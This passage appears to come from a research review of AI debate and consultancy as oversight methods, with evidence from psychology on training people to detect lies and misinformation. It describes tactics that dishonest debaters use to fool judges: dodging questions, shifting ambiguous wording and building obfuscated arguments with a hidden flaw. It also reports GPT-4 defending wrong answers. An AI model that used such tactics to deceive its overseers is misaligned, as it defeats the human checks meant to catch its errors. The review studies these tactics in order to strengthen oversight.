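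*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), an account of debate experiments at OpenAI, describes a stricter version. Judges were to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a debater caught lying should lose, and the judge could accept anything both debaters agreed on. Looking for evidence of a lie is also much easier than weighing two complete cases. The assumption may be false, but Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't affect the outcome of ideal training, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this rule, the best debaters will be honest. They had not settled what would happen earlier in training, when both debaters may still be lying and a judge who treats all lies alike gives them little reason to lie less.

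Michael and colleagues dropped the rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. They let judges decide how much a false statement should count. A judge who can't see the story often can't tell whether a statement is a lie, a mistake or a defensible reading.

A false statement is weaker evidence of dishonesty when honest debaters make more mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge catches 30% of dishonest debaters and 5% of honest ones in a false statement, independently of each other. When the judge catches exactly one of the two debaters, it is the dishonest one 89% of the time. If the judge catches 15% of honest debaters, the figure falls to 71%, and an automatic loss would often punish the honest debater. If the judge catches only 1% of them, it rises to 98%.

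The judges developed a norm against obvious lies anyway, and it sometimes led them to the wrong verdict. In 8% of the misjudged debates, or about two of 24, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. Dishonest debaters also sometimes convinced a judge that the honest one had lied, and at least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. Michael and colleagues expect the norm to become more useful as debaters improve, which fits the arithmetic above. They also suggest letting judges announce at the start how severely they will punish lies, so that researchers can compare different rules.

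### The OpenAI physics debates

A rule against lies is useful only if debaters say something definite enough to be false. In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters could often avoid making such definite claims. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One problem is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In the early debates, two people who understood the problem defended different answers in messages of up to 350 characters. The team later aimed for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

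The team first planned to use judges from Mechanical Turk but worried that they would rush the task even after screening. It then tried people it describes as "very smart and motivated", who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. The team reports little about how much judging these people had done before, so the result is evidence about intelligence and effort more than about experience.

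The team then did most of its testing internally. When it used outside judges from Positly, another recruitment site, it again got poor verdicts, at least partly because of inattention or weak critical reasoning. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the screening test the team introduced in response, which accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition kept out anyone who might solve the problem without the debate.

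Dishonest debaters evaded questions by ignoring them, pretending to misunderstand them, or saying they were too vague to answer. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then asked the honest debater a new question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions were still unanswered. Dishonest debaters could also control the discussion by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making only true statements within that framework.

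The team responded with structured debate. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims, and the opponent objects to some of them. The debater accepts or contests each objection. The next round covers only one contested objection, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate. A debater can no longer change the subject, and the judge has much less to remember.

### Ambiguous wording and cross-examination

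Short claims are easy to judge, but a debater can easily reinterpret them when challenged. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). Suppose a dishonest debater says there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the opponent disputes the second claim, the debater says that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the opponent objects that this counts 5 twice, the debater says that "between" excludes 5. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but they give "between" contradictory meanings.

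The same thing happened in the physics debates. One debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

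Telling judges to rule against ambiguous statements would not solve this, because honest debaters can't avoid ambiguity either when an argument must fit in 250 characters. Instead, Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination, in which a debater can ask an earlier copy of the opponent a question of up to 200 characters. The copy doesn't know which step is now under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and up to 10, only 7 qualifies and the second claim is false. If different copies give different answers, the debater can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes almost none of the judge's time.

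With human debaters, the team used a substitute that relied on good faith. When an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the statement it concerned and continued with the meaning fixed. Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of judges' accuracy with and without it.

Irving and colleagues measured how much it helps to make a lying debater commit to an answer, though their judge was an AI trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing six pixels in total to the judge. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could win by getting the judge to choose any wrong digit. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The judge was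 the same in both versions, so the improvement came entirely from the rule that the liar must commit.

### Long arguments with one hidden flaw

Cross-examination works when the honest debater knows where the false step is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can build what they call an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows where the false step is.

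Barnes and Christiano illustrate obfuscated arguments with a very large number that a standard test shows is not prime, although neither debater can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is far harder than testing for primality. In the physics debates, however, they found no such difference between honest and obfuscated arguments, and as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied.

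The method is simple in its logical form. To defend a false answer *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that both sides think is about 50% likely, and makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false, and if *A* is true, the second is false because *F* is false. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten steps there are 1,024 claims, 1,023 of them true. If the honest debater has to guess which one to dispute, even a judge who is always right about individual claims will side with the liar 99.9% of the time.

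Teaching judges to distrust long arguments wouldn't help either, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out only part of their honest arguments about two of the physics questions, and each already had more than 20 steps. In these arguments, the judge would often have to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favor the honest debater. A judge who looked for the flaw by checking claims at random would need to check 922 of the 1,024 claims for a 90% chance of finding it, so the debate would save hardly any work.

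Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in debates about stories, where a few verified quotations can often settle a dispute. They hope that judges who can't resolve an argument will report low confidence, which calibration training might encourage. At worst, judges could decide a debate only when one side has proved its case. That would avoid confident mistakes, but judges could no longer treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence that it is true. AISI points to prover-estimator debate, a newer procedure with theoretical results on when it avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments. Nobody had yet tested it, so AISI asks researchers to try it with people.

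### Which problems can instruction solve?

The OpenAI team mostly dealt with these tactics by changing the rules, but some of them look at least partly teachable.

| Tactic | What a well-instructed judge could do | What the OpenAI team did |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging questions | List open questions and hold them against whoever leaves them unanswered | Limited each round to one disputed claim |
| True claims that mislead when combined | Ask whether the claims would support the answer even if all were true | Made this a separate question that debaters can dispute |
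| Ambiguous wording | Ask for a definition early, before the debater knows which step the opponent will attack | Added cross-examination |
| Obfuscated arguments | Report low confidence | Found no solution |

Instruction seems most promising against dodged questions, because the judge can see when a question goes unanswered. But the hour-long debates suggest that cleverness and attention are not enough, and that a judge would probably also need a written list. Defining terms early helps only with words the judge already suspects. A judge facing an obfuscated argument can at best avoid being confidently wrong.

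### Advice from the New York University judges

The New York University group worked on a different problem, which was how to get useful evidence from somebody who may be hiding it. Most of its advice is for consultancy:

- Ask for the text around a quotation, and say exactly which lines you want.
- Ask for passages from parts of the story that the consultant hasn't mentioned, choosing places where something important probably happens, or even choosing at random. Long extracts from the beginning and the end are also useful.
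- Ask for evidence against the other answer. If you ask for evidence in its favor, the consultant can simply say that there is none.
- Describe how the other answer could be true, and ask the consultant to disprove your account. Both honest and dishonest consultants will then look harder for evidence, which gives a lie more chances to come out.
- Don't trust consultants just because they respond attentively to your questions.

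For debates and consultancies with GPT-4, the group also advised judges to be suspicious of arguments with few quotations, or with quotations that had little to do with the claims around them.

Asking for the surrounding text helped in the debate about Pashkov, the spy who sold arms to two Cubans. The judge twice asked the dishonest debater for the whole passage about the sale. The debater replied that it was too long but quoted as much as would fit, including a line in which Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table. Pashkov later left this invoice in the stolen car, so the dishonest debater had confirmed part of the case for the other answer.

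### An invented example

Suppose a judge has to decide why Venn, the keeper of the fuelling station, won't let the relief ship unload. This time there is only a consultant, who argues that Venn is hiding stolen ore. The consultant quotes the line about her counting the sacks twice and writing down the smaller number, and adds, without a quotation, that she has sold ore before. The judge puts the probability of theft at 65%, but treats the earlier sales as unproven and asks for the sentence after the one about the sacks. It is "A split sack was no sack, by company rules." Venn may have written down the smaller number because she left out split sacks, so the judge goes back to 50%.

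The judge then suggests a rival explanation, that perhaps Venn wants nothing to leave the ship because she thinks the crew is ill, and asks what in the story rules this out. The consultant quotes "All hands fit, said the morning's signal." This seems to count against illness until the judge asks for the next sentence, "Four days of signals, and not one in the captain's own voice." If the captain can't speak, the reassuring signal is suspicious. The consultant still has no quotation about earlier sales, and the judge ends at 80% for illness.

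A more skilful consultant might have quoted a different line or made an excuse not to continue the passage. The judge would then have had less evidence, but also a reason to stop with lower confidence.

### Testing evidence and recognising habits

The questions in this example test the evidence. They would also have helped an honest consultant arguing for illness, because the surrounding text would have supported the case. Their value depends mainly on what is in the story, so they should still be useful with a new consultant, as long as the consultant has to answer them.

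Other advice relied on the habits of GPT-4. The group recommended asking it for a summary of the whole story, or about the other answer, because its replies often revealed when it was defending a wrong answer. GPT-4 does seem to have been bad at this kind of deception. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies in which it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one and 60% when a human consultant argued for the wrong one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may partly explain this. A debater trained to win would quickly lose these habits, and a judge who had learned to look for them might then take their absence as a sign of honesty.

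Judges can apply the advice about quotations in two ways. They can treat a claim without a quotation as unproven, which is a test of evidence, or they can treat a debater who quotes little as a liar, which is a guess from habit and a poor one outside the group's experience with GPT-4. Human consultants filled an average of 402 of the 500 characters available for new quotations in each round, though they were defending the wrong answer about half the time. The two debaters in a human debate together filled 362, and GPT-4 as a consultant filled only 169. GPT-4 quoted little in general, and a person who quoted a lot was not necessarily honest.

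Judges also differed more from each other when GPT-4 was the consultant than in any other condition. Michael and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 97% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below average only about 52%. Perhaps some judges had learned GPT-4's habits and others had not, but there were only 76 of these sessions, so the estimate is very uncertain.

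### Has anyone tested the advice?

Michael and colleagues did not compare judges who received their advice with judges who did not, and they report no comparison of accuracy before and after the sessions. The list is best read as what experienced judges believed had worked.

Trials of checklists, rubrics or warnings for debate judges are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, all participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right, so the results can't show whether warning judges of this helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared two procedures, debate and consultancy, rather than judges who had learned to look for different things.

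In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the AI judge was told to ignore persuasive language and to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced result without proving it. The second instruction, a strict rule against unsupported claims, stops a model from winning by citing a theorem that doesn't exist. But the reduction in reward hacking came from adding an opponent, so it doesn't show how much these instructions contributed.

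Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, propose that judges explain their verdicts, ideally with reference to a rubric, and that debaters produce the original source of their evidence on request, as in formal competitions. This resembles the checklists that Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich recommended for courtroom judges, but it is a plan for collecting data, not an experiment. Attention to evidence also may not be enough. In an experiment with detective stories, Liu and colleagues found that no type of reasoning judges reported, including reliance on physical evidence, protected them from the biases planted in the arguments.

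AISI's list of open problems includes which questions judges should ask an expert model. Testing the New York University advice would require live consultants, because judges can't ask a recorded one new questions. AI models could now play this role cheaply. Researchers would need to compare judges who read the advice with judges who read something neutral. They would also need to measure accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants, since judges who merely became more suspicious would catch more liars but also reject more honest experts. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% against dishonest consultants, each group would need about 350 consultancies with dishonest ones and about as many with honest ones.

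## What training against lies and misinformation has achieved in other fields

Few controlled trials have tested training for debate judges, but psychologists have run dozens on teaching people to detect lies, recognise misleading news and forecast events. These tasks lack an opponent who exposes the liar's mistakes, so the results apply only partly to debate. They still suggest how much a short course can achieve, and they show an easy mistake to make when measuring its effect.

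### Teaching people to detect lies

Without training, people are barely better than chance at telling whether a stranger is lying. *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015) gives an average accuracy of 54% over more than 24,000 judgments. People recognised 61% of true stories but only 48% of lies. Experience doesn't seem to help. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) reports that police officers and other professionals do about as well as everyone else, and that across 13 studies accuracy had almost no correlation with experience (*r* = −0.08). This suggests that debate judges may not improve just by judging, although police officers often don't find out whether a suspect told the truth.

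Hauch and colleagues combined 30 studies (3,614 participants) that compared trained people with an untrained group. On average, training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. Driskell's 2012 meta-analysis reported a larger effect, 0.50, from 16 published studies. It left out 13 studies that Hauch and colleagues found, with an average effect of only 0.08.

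The results of individual studies ranged from −0.67, where training made people worse, to 1.42. Much depended on what the course taught.

| What the training consisted of | Studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in what the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 |
| A combination of methods | 9 | 0.34 |
| Signs in the speaker's voice or body language | 10 | 0.28 |
| Feedback alone | 4 | 0.19 |

The courses on what speakers say mostly taught signs of truthfulness. People describing something that really happened tend to give more detail and more often correct themselves or admit that they have forgotten something. *Teaching professionals to detect deception* (2012) tested a two-and-a-half-hour workshop of this type on 99 staff at a high-security forensic hospital. Their accuracy on written transcripts rose from 61% to 70%, though practice may explain some of the gain, because the same people were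 tested before and after. Training in reading faces has done worse. *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, by Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues, randomly assigned 90 people to a course on fleeting facial expressions, a sham course or no course, and the real course did not make people better at detecting lies.

Debate judges read text, so they have to rely on content anyway. But a language model can put details and self-corrections into a false argument as easily as into a true one, and a judge trained to trust them would be easier to fool. More generally, training works when it directs people to evidence that differs between truths and lies. Hauch cites research suggesting that people mostly rely on the right signs already and do badly because the signs are weak. Judges in a hidden-passage task have better evidence, since a verified quotation is much more informative than a pause or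 a nod.

Courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect on average, while longer ones had effects of 0.4 to 0.5. Written instructions worked, alone or with a lecture, but lectures and videos alone did not, perhaps because people could reread the text. Courses with practice examples did no better than those without. These comparisons are between studies that differed in many other ways, and most participants were students, so the results are only a rough guide to designing a course for judges.

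Eleven of the studies reported accuracy for truths and lies separately. Training improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations but had almost no effect on the recognition of truths (0.06). Courses that taught signs of truthfulness, however, improved the recognition of truths by 0.78 standard deviations. People may therefore have learned mainly to say "lie" or "truth" more often, depending on what they were taught to look for. Hauch and colleagues describe two experiments in which researchers deliberately taught useless signs of lying or of truthfulness, and people still gave the matching answer more often.

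### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Discrimination is the ability to tell true statements from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to believe or doubt statements. A course can change either one without changing the other.

Suppose a judge hears 100 true statements and 100 false ones before taking a course. The table shows two possible results of the course.

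| Judge | Truths believed | Lies caught | Accuracy | Discrimination (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 80 | 50 | 65% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Afterwards, if the judge is only more doubtful | 50 | 80 | 65% | 0.84 | +0.42 |
| Afterwards, if the judge is better at telling them apart | 80 | 80 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |

In both cases the judge catches 80 lies instead of 50. A study that tested people only on lies would report the same success for both, even though the doubtful judge also rejects 30 more true statements.

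The last two columns use the standard formulas, as given by Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*:

*d′* = *z*(share of truths believed) − *z*(share of lies believed)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of truths believed) + *z*(share of lies believed)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is about 0.84 and *z*(0.2) is about −0.84. Before the course, the judge believes 80% of truths and 50% of lies, which gives *d′* = 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. The more doubtful judge believes 50% of truths and 20% of lies, which gives the same result, *d′* = 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84. A positive *c* means the judge leans towards doubt.

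### Why doubt matters more in consultancy

A judge in consultancy has to decide whether to believe a single expert, so a general increase in doubt changes verdicts directly. If the 200 statements in the table were 200 consultancies, half with dishonest consultants, the more doubtful judge would reverse at least 60 verdicts and be no more accurate overall. Michael and colleagues' judges seem to have leaned toward doubt with GPT-4, since they rejected its wrong answers more reliably than they accepted its right ones.

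Overall accuracy stays the same in the example only because half of the consultants are dishonest. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy would be 77% before the course and 53% afterwards, when the judge is more doubtful. Training that looks harmless in an experiment on consultancy could therefore lower accuracy when people supervise a mostly honest system.

In a debate, the judge must choose one of two sides. A judge who starts to trust both debaters less will usually still prefer the same one, because the loss of trust affects both sides equally. If the judge assesses the two cases separately and picks the more convincing one, signal detection theory predicts an accuracy of Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The formula doesn't contain *c* at all. It gives 72% for the judge before the course, 72% after a mere increase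 in doubt, and 88% after a real improvement in discrimination. (The calculation leaves out anything the debaters do to expose each other's mistakes.)

Doubt can still affect a debate indirectly. A doubtful judge may report less confidence or ask for more rounds. The judge may also doubt one side more than the other. For instance, a judge who has learned to distrust emotional language will be unfair to an honest debater whose quotations come from an emotional scene.

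### Games and videos about manipulation

Inoculation trains people to resist manipulation by first exposing them to a weak dose of it. The best-known example is *Bad News*, a free browser game that Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden introduced to researchers in 2019. Players run a fake news site and gain followers by using six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, attacks on opponents' credibility, and trolling. More than a million people have played it, according to Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*. In the first evaluation, about 14,000 players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing than before.

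Better discrimination would produce this result, but so would greater doubt. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Participants had rated headlines on a scale, for example from 1 to 7. For each point on the scale, the researchers plotted the share of true headlines rated at least that high against the share of false ones. The area under the resulting curve measures discrimination, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Greater doubt alone moves a person along the curve without changing the area.

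When the true and false headlines were comparable, neither game improved discrimination. Players mostly rated all headlines as less reliable, including the true ones. In one experiment with 1,216 people, discrimination rose by 0.02 standard deviations, while the lean towards doubt grew by 0.37. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), which used new data with more true items, similarly found that the game made people more doubtful but had little or no effect on discrimination.

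One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, in which discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. All of them rated one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the improvement may have occurred only because the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discrimination, measured as the area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. They found no significant increase in doubt either, except in the group that saw the headlines in the original order. Each test had only eight headlines, two of them true, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

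Whether extra doubt does harm depends on whether people already believe too readily or doubt too readily. People listening to a stranger's story lean towards believing it, but Pfänder and Altay report that people judging news lean towards doubting it. They analysed 303 results from 67 papers. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the results, but in 203 they made more mistakes about true news than about false news. A course that increases doubt would therefore correct the lean when people judge a stranger's story but worsen it when they judge news. Anyone who wants to train judges for consultancy should first measure which way those judges lean.

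### Do these courses improve discrimination after all?

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) is the main reply to the critics, and van der Linden is a co-author. It reanalyses 33 experiments with 37,025 participants using signal detection theory, as the critics had urged. Both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information, without making them more doubtful in general.

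The 33 experiments provide much more data than the five studies in the earlier reanalysis, but Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that they all come from the same extended research group. If they share a weakness, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them does not remove it. Stafford still moved some way back towards thinking that inoculation works.

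Other syntheses disagree with each other. Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, combined 42 studies of games and other formats. Inoculation lowered belief in false information by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in real information by 0.20, as better discrimination would. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pools individual data from 30 experiments and 30,530 people, finds that inoculation and media literacy training only made people more doubtful of true and false information alike. Paying people for accuracy did improve discrimination, without making them more doubtful. If this holds for debate, some of judges' mistakes may come from lack of effort, and a bonus for correct verdicts would be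 a cheap alternative to a course.

Recent trials have found real but narrow gains. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested 50-second videos on scapegoating, discrediting opponents, and taking things out of context. Dishonest debaters also do the last of these when they use misleading quotations. Compared with a control group, viewers became better at distinguishing manipulative posts from neutral ones. The 20-second versions helped people name the technique but mostly did not help them distinguish the posts. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* divided climate statements into four types, and training in judging accuracy helped with only one, false claims that favored delaying action. The effect was 0.11 standard deviations.

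Teaching people about manipulation probably improves discrimination somewhat when the test closely resembles the lesson, but the evidence for a broader improvement is weak. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that *Bad News* in particular may not help because it teaches people to spot falsehoods but not to recognise truths, and because some of its warning signs, such as polarised coverage, are also common in reputable newspapers and other reliable sources. Lessons for debate judges could run into the same problem, because honest debaters also make emotional arguments, attack their opponents, and leave things out.

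### How long the effects last and how far they reach

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people on how quickly inoculation wears off. One experiment used a text warning about a misleading petition on climate science. The text's effect was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. Among participants who read the text again on day eight, the effect on day 29 was 0.48, but this was not significantly larger than the effect among those who read it only once.

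The effect of *Bad News* began at about the same size, 0.78, but fell to 0.24 after nine days and was no longer statistically significant. Maertens and colleagues measured it by ratings of misleading posts, so the decline may reflect fading doubt as well as fading skill. Inoculation videos still had an effect after about a month. People's memory of the lesson predicted how long the effect lasted better than their motivation to resist manipulation did. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a game disappeared within two months but lasted for three when people took repeated tests. Judges would probably need a refresher within weeks of a single lesson, and judging practice debates might be enough.

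The text in the first experiment dealt with one specific falsehood. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes such lessons from lessons about techniques used in many falsehoods. Judges need lessons about techniques because nobody can tell them in advance which false claims they will meet.

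But people who recognize a technique in a lesson may not notice it elsewhere. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed people a 90-second video about emotional manipulation while they scrolled through a simulated feed. The video came from a series that Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) describe in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. Each video warns viewers, explains a manipulation technique, and gives harmless examples, such as a cartoon clip.

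| What the feed contained | Did the video reduce sharing of emotional posts? |
|---|---|
| Real posts (two experiments) | No |
| Invented posts using several manipulation techniques | No |
| Invented posts, either emotionally manipulative or neutral | Yes, by 0.16 standard deviations |

The video helped only when emotional manipulation was the only kind of manipulation in the feed. It may have failed otherwise partly because people share posts for reasons other than accuracy, and nobody had asked them to look for manipulation. A debate judge has been asked to look for it, but still faces several techniques at once and doesn't know which to expect, as in the experiments where the video failed.

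A technique the course never mentioned is harder still. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review of ways to help people cope with online manipulation, concludes that inoculation does not work against new or unexpected techniques and recommends updating it regularly. Regular updates suit threats that change slowly, but a debater in training can change its tactics as soon as the old ones stop winning.

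### Forecasting

Forecasting is the most encouraging comparison, because brief training improved accuracy on hundreds of varied questions over several years. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers in the Good Judgment Project to receive training or not. The course taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. The volunteers then gave probabilities for events such as elections and conflicts, and received a score once the outcome was known.

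The training improved calibration and resolution. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is the forecasting equivalent of discrimination, so the trained group had not just become more cautious.

*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) followed forecasting training over four years. Each year, the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule based on the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, training would bring the average down to between 0.18 and 0.19, a modest gain from less than an hour of training.

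Forecasters who practised more also did better, but this is weaker evidence than the result for training because they chose how many questions to answer, and the most motivated may have been better from the start.

Debate judges could use much of the same course, especially the parts on calibration. The course should help less with the verdict itself, because forecasters have no opponent.

### When feedback teaches

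In an earlier meta-analysis cited by Hauch and colleagues, feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations across all kinds of tasks. In lie detection, the average was 0.19, and it fell to 0.06 when Hauch and colleagues removed one unusually successful study. They suggest that the effect was small because participants learned only whether they had been right, not which signs they should have used. Three other studies combined feedback with instruction about signs and had much larger effects of 0.49, 0.54 and 1.50.

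Outcome feedback alone teaches people little about lies, partly because it takes many judgments to confirm that a weak sign of lying works. Suppose a trainee keeps a perfect tally of how often a sign is right. If it is right 54% of the time, the trainee needs about 1,200 judgments for an 80% chance of telling it from a coin toss, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If it is right 80% of the time, about 20 judgments are enough. The studies that Hauch and colleagues reviewed asked people to judge about 20 statements on average. Feedback therefore has to be frequent, especially when the available evidence is weak.

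It helps if a correction also identifies the cause of the mistake, because the learner then has fewer explanations to test. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) had 191 people play the game *Bad News* and then rate 12 posts. After each rating, half learned whether the post was real, whether they had rated it correctly, and which manipulation technique it used. A week later, everyone rated a different set of posts without feedback. Compared with the group that had only played the game, the feedback group rated false posts 0.56 standard deviations lower and real posts 1.03 higher, which suggests that feedback made people better at telling the two apart rather than more doubtful of posts in general.

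The feedback in this experiment praised only extreme ratings, so it may also have taught people to use the ends of the scale. A second experiment therefore compared three versions, one of which told people only whether they were right. Leder and colleagues describe the benefit as robust across different kinds of feedback. This does not contradict the lie-detection results, because the players had just learned about the techniques and could often work out what had misled them. When the team later added feedback exercises to the public version of *Bad News*, the gains in discrimination were much smaller, at 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations in the three tests that Seabrooke and colleagues list.

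Feedback should also come promptly, while people still remember what persuaded them. Forecasters often wait months for an outcome, but they can write down their reasons and later compare them with what happened. A trainer of debate judges can reveal the correct answer, and the passage that settles the question, as soon as a practice debate ends. A judge who wrongly decided that Venn was stealing ore would learn more from seeing the line about split sacks than from hearing only that the answer was illness.

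Full debates provide this kind of correction slowly. Even the New York University judges made only about one mistake each in debates between people. Short exercises could provide far more correction. A trainer could show a judge a claim and a quotation, ask whether the quotation supports the claim, and then reveal the surrounding text. At a minute each, a judge could do 60 in an hour. About half of the quotations should support the claim, so that judges learn when to believe a debater as well as when to doubt one.

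## Do trained judges resist tactics they have not met?

A judge who practices by checking sixty quotations against their surrounding text will probably get better at checking quotations. How much that helps later depends on what has changed since the practice. The question or the debater may be new, or the debater may use a tactic the judge did not meet in practice. A judge could cope with one of these changes but not another.

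### New questions, new debaters, new tactics

Suppose a judge has practised on debates about Venn, the keeper of the fuelling station, and has learned to ask for the line that follows a quotation. If the skill transfers to new questions, the judge will still ask for the next line when the debate is about another story. If it transfers to new debaters, the judge will do as well against a person or model who writes and lies differently. Transfer to new tactics means resisting a trick the judge did not meet in practice. For instance, a debater might describe Venn's miscount in an auditor's language so that a weak inference sounds like a professional finding, and asking for the next line would not help the judge resist this.

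Most of the evidence is about new questions. The New York University judges saw only one question per story, so their 84% accuracy was entirely on unfamiliar plots. Khan and colleagues' judges practised on easy questions about magazine articles and then reached 88% on hard questions about fiction. Whatever these judges relied on clearly works for more than one text. But neither team had a group without practice, so the judges may have had the skill before they trained. According to Michael and colleagues, it is an open problem whether people's verdicts stay accurate and well calibrated in other subjects and on very hard questions.

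Carro and colleagues found an eight-point gain on related subtopics, but this is a different kind of carry-over. Even if the gain was not due to chance, it shows only that correcting a belief about one fact also corrected beliefs about related facts, not that anyone became a better judge.

### The New York University judges meet GPT-4

The best evidence on new debaters comes from the New York University experiment, where GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some sessions from July 2023. By then, many of the judges had spent months on debates between people. The judges were right in 78% of 87 debates between copies of GPT-4 and in 80% of 76 consultancies with it. The drop from 84% in human debates to 78% with GPT-4 could be due to chance, so their skill seems at first to have transferred well.

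Their scores were much worse. On the logarithmic scoring rule, they averaged −1.20 in GPT-4 debates and −1.16 in GPT-4 consultancies, both below the −1 for reporting 50% and stopping immediately. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of each figure, so even without it these judges scored about the same as if they had always reported 50%, although they picked the right answer roughly four times in five. Somebody who was right 78% of the time and reported 78% every time would have averaged −0.76. The judges lost points because they often stayed between 50% and 60% during the debates and were overconfident when they reported 90% or more.

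These results can't show how well judges' training transfers to unfamiliar tactics, because GPT-4 differed from the human debaters in ability as well as style. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% when people debated. Judges rated how well it answered its opponent at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people. When an honest debater keeps repeating the same quotation, even a well-trained judge has little evidence to use. But in consultancy, GPT-4 helped the judges by being bad at defending wrong answers.

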